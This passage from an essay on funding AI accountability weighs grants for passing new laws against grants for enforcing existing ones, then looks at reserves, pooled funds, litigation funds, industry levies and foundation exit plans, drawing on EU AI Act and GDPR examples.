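When the harms are the same size, paying for compliance is worth two and a half times as much as the campaign. It would match the campaign even if it raised compliance by only 2 percentage points, since 2% × 50% × 100 is 1. If the new law addresses a harm ten times as large, the campaign is worth four times as much as the compliance grant, which would have to raise compliance by 20 points to match it.

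But a larger harm can favour enforcement if an existing law already covers it. A grant that raises compliance with that law by 5 points is then worth 25 units, more than any row in the table. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, so funders who care most about severe AI risks can also choose enforcement.

The best-researched input is how much a campaign changes a law's chances of passing, and 5 points looks generous. With Kang's average of 0.05 points, the ordinary campaign would be worth 0.01 instead of 1. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found a much larger effect for all the lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill combined. It lowered the bill's chance of enactment by 13 points, because opponents lobbied more effectively than supporters. A campaign that raised a law's chances by that much would be worth 2.6, almost the same as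 the compliance grant.

Neither study measures what one foundation grant can do, since both combine the efforts of many organisations with conflicting aims. Kang (2015) also notes that lobbying may affect which policies Congress discusses, and that this effect needs more research. A grant that gets a neglected idea onto the agenda might achieve more than one that funds another organisation in a crowded debate. Lobbying can also be a good investment even if it only slightly changes a policy's chance of being enacted. Kang estimated that major energy firms earned average returns of over 130% on their lobbying, because so much money was at stake.

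The law's chance of survival is a rougher guess. Eric Patashnik's figures imply that 60–66% of American federal programmes survive their first decade intact, so 50% is somewhat pessimistic, particularly as an amended law can keep much of its value. The new law in the example would face the same risk. If the 20% compliance figure doesn't already account for it, the campaign's value falls to 0.5, and a gain of only 1 point from the compliance grant would match it.

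The compliance figures are the weakest inputs. In New York, researchers couldn't calculate a compliance rate, so nobody could have detected a 5-point gain. The relative size of the harms is partly a matter of values, and AI safety and accountability funders disagree about it more than about any other input.

A foundation can still work backwards by calculating the smallest gain in compliance that would justify a grant, then asking people who know the regulator whether that gain is realistic. A gain of 2 points may sound plausible if the regulator investigates good complaints, but much less plausible if it ignores them.

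### Ways to pay for it

Foundations could start by reserving part of each campaign grant for the period after the vote. Atlantic's board might have balked at an extra $10 million for implementing health reform, but Atlantic would have had to spend most of it only if the bill passed. If the bill had an even chance of passing, the expected cost would have been about $5 million, which would have been easier to defend to the board.

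Some of the money has to come before the vote, when preparation starts. The foundation should also keep the right to choose who gets the rest, because the campaign group may lack the skills and contacts for the next stage. Grantmakers In Health advises funders to decide with advocates what skills the advocates need instead of guessing.

A reserve works for a foundation that is already paying for a campaign. Pooled funds are more useful for foundations that start funding later or have no in-house experts. They can also make the many small grants that national groups need, for example to monitor how each of the EU's 27 governments staffs its AI authorities. But pooled funds can commit money to a grantee only for as many years as their members have committed to contribute.

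Litigation funds are narrower, but they have projects waiting. In 2025 the Digital Freedom Fund had to turn down about 61 applications that its reviewers had rated positively. At its average grant size, funding them would have cost about €2 million, less than 3% of the annual lobbying spending declared by the 23 biggest technology lobbyists. Some of these projects were probably weaker than the ones the fund chose, but few other options can turn €2 million into legal work so quickly. Litigation is a poor fit for a foundation that wants to influence technical standards, since a lawsuit usually comes too late for that.

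Levies on regulated companies would answer Reich's complaint about the state's duty, because the industry would pay for supervision instead of charity. A levy equal to 5% of the €73 million in declared lobbying would raise €3.65 million a year, more than the roughly €2.8 million the European AI & Society Fund has awarded in its three rounds of grants for implementation and accountability. Turnover in the EU would be a better basis for a real levy, because companies declare their own lobbying budgets and could declare less, whereas turnover would be harder to hide.

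If outside groups got a share of a levy, somebody other than the regulator would have to choose them. In *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, the philosopher Emma Saunders-Hastings suggests public grants, with juries or lotteries selecting the recipients. A lottery among all applicants would fund some bad projects, but a jury could first remove the weak ones. Foundations can't create a levy themselves, and the companies that would pay it would lobby against it. This option therefore needs a campaign and won't help groups pay salaries next year.

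Even a funder that supports implementation will eventually leave, and can plan its exit from the start. Reich favours time limits for foundations themselves, and Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* suggests the discovery argument fits foundations that spend all their money better than those that last forever. But a closing date doesn't guarantee good planning, as Atlantic found after the health vote.

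Tying the exit to events would work better than choosing a date. A foundation could promise to stay until the regulator has permanent staff, courts have decided the first cases and another source of money is in place. The promise would also need a time limit, because a government could otherwise prolong the grants by not hiring permanent staff. Under the GDPR, noyb's first complaints took four years and eight months to produce a fine against Meta, which gives some idea of how long to allow. If the first complaints about hiring software under the AI Act are filed on 2 December 2027 and take as long, the decisions will come in August 2032.
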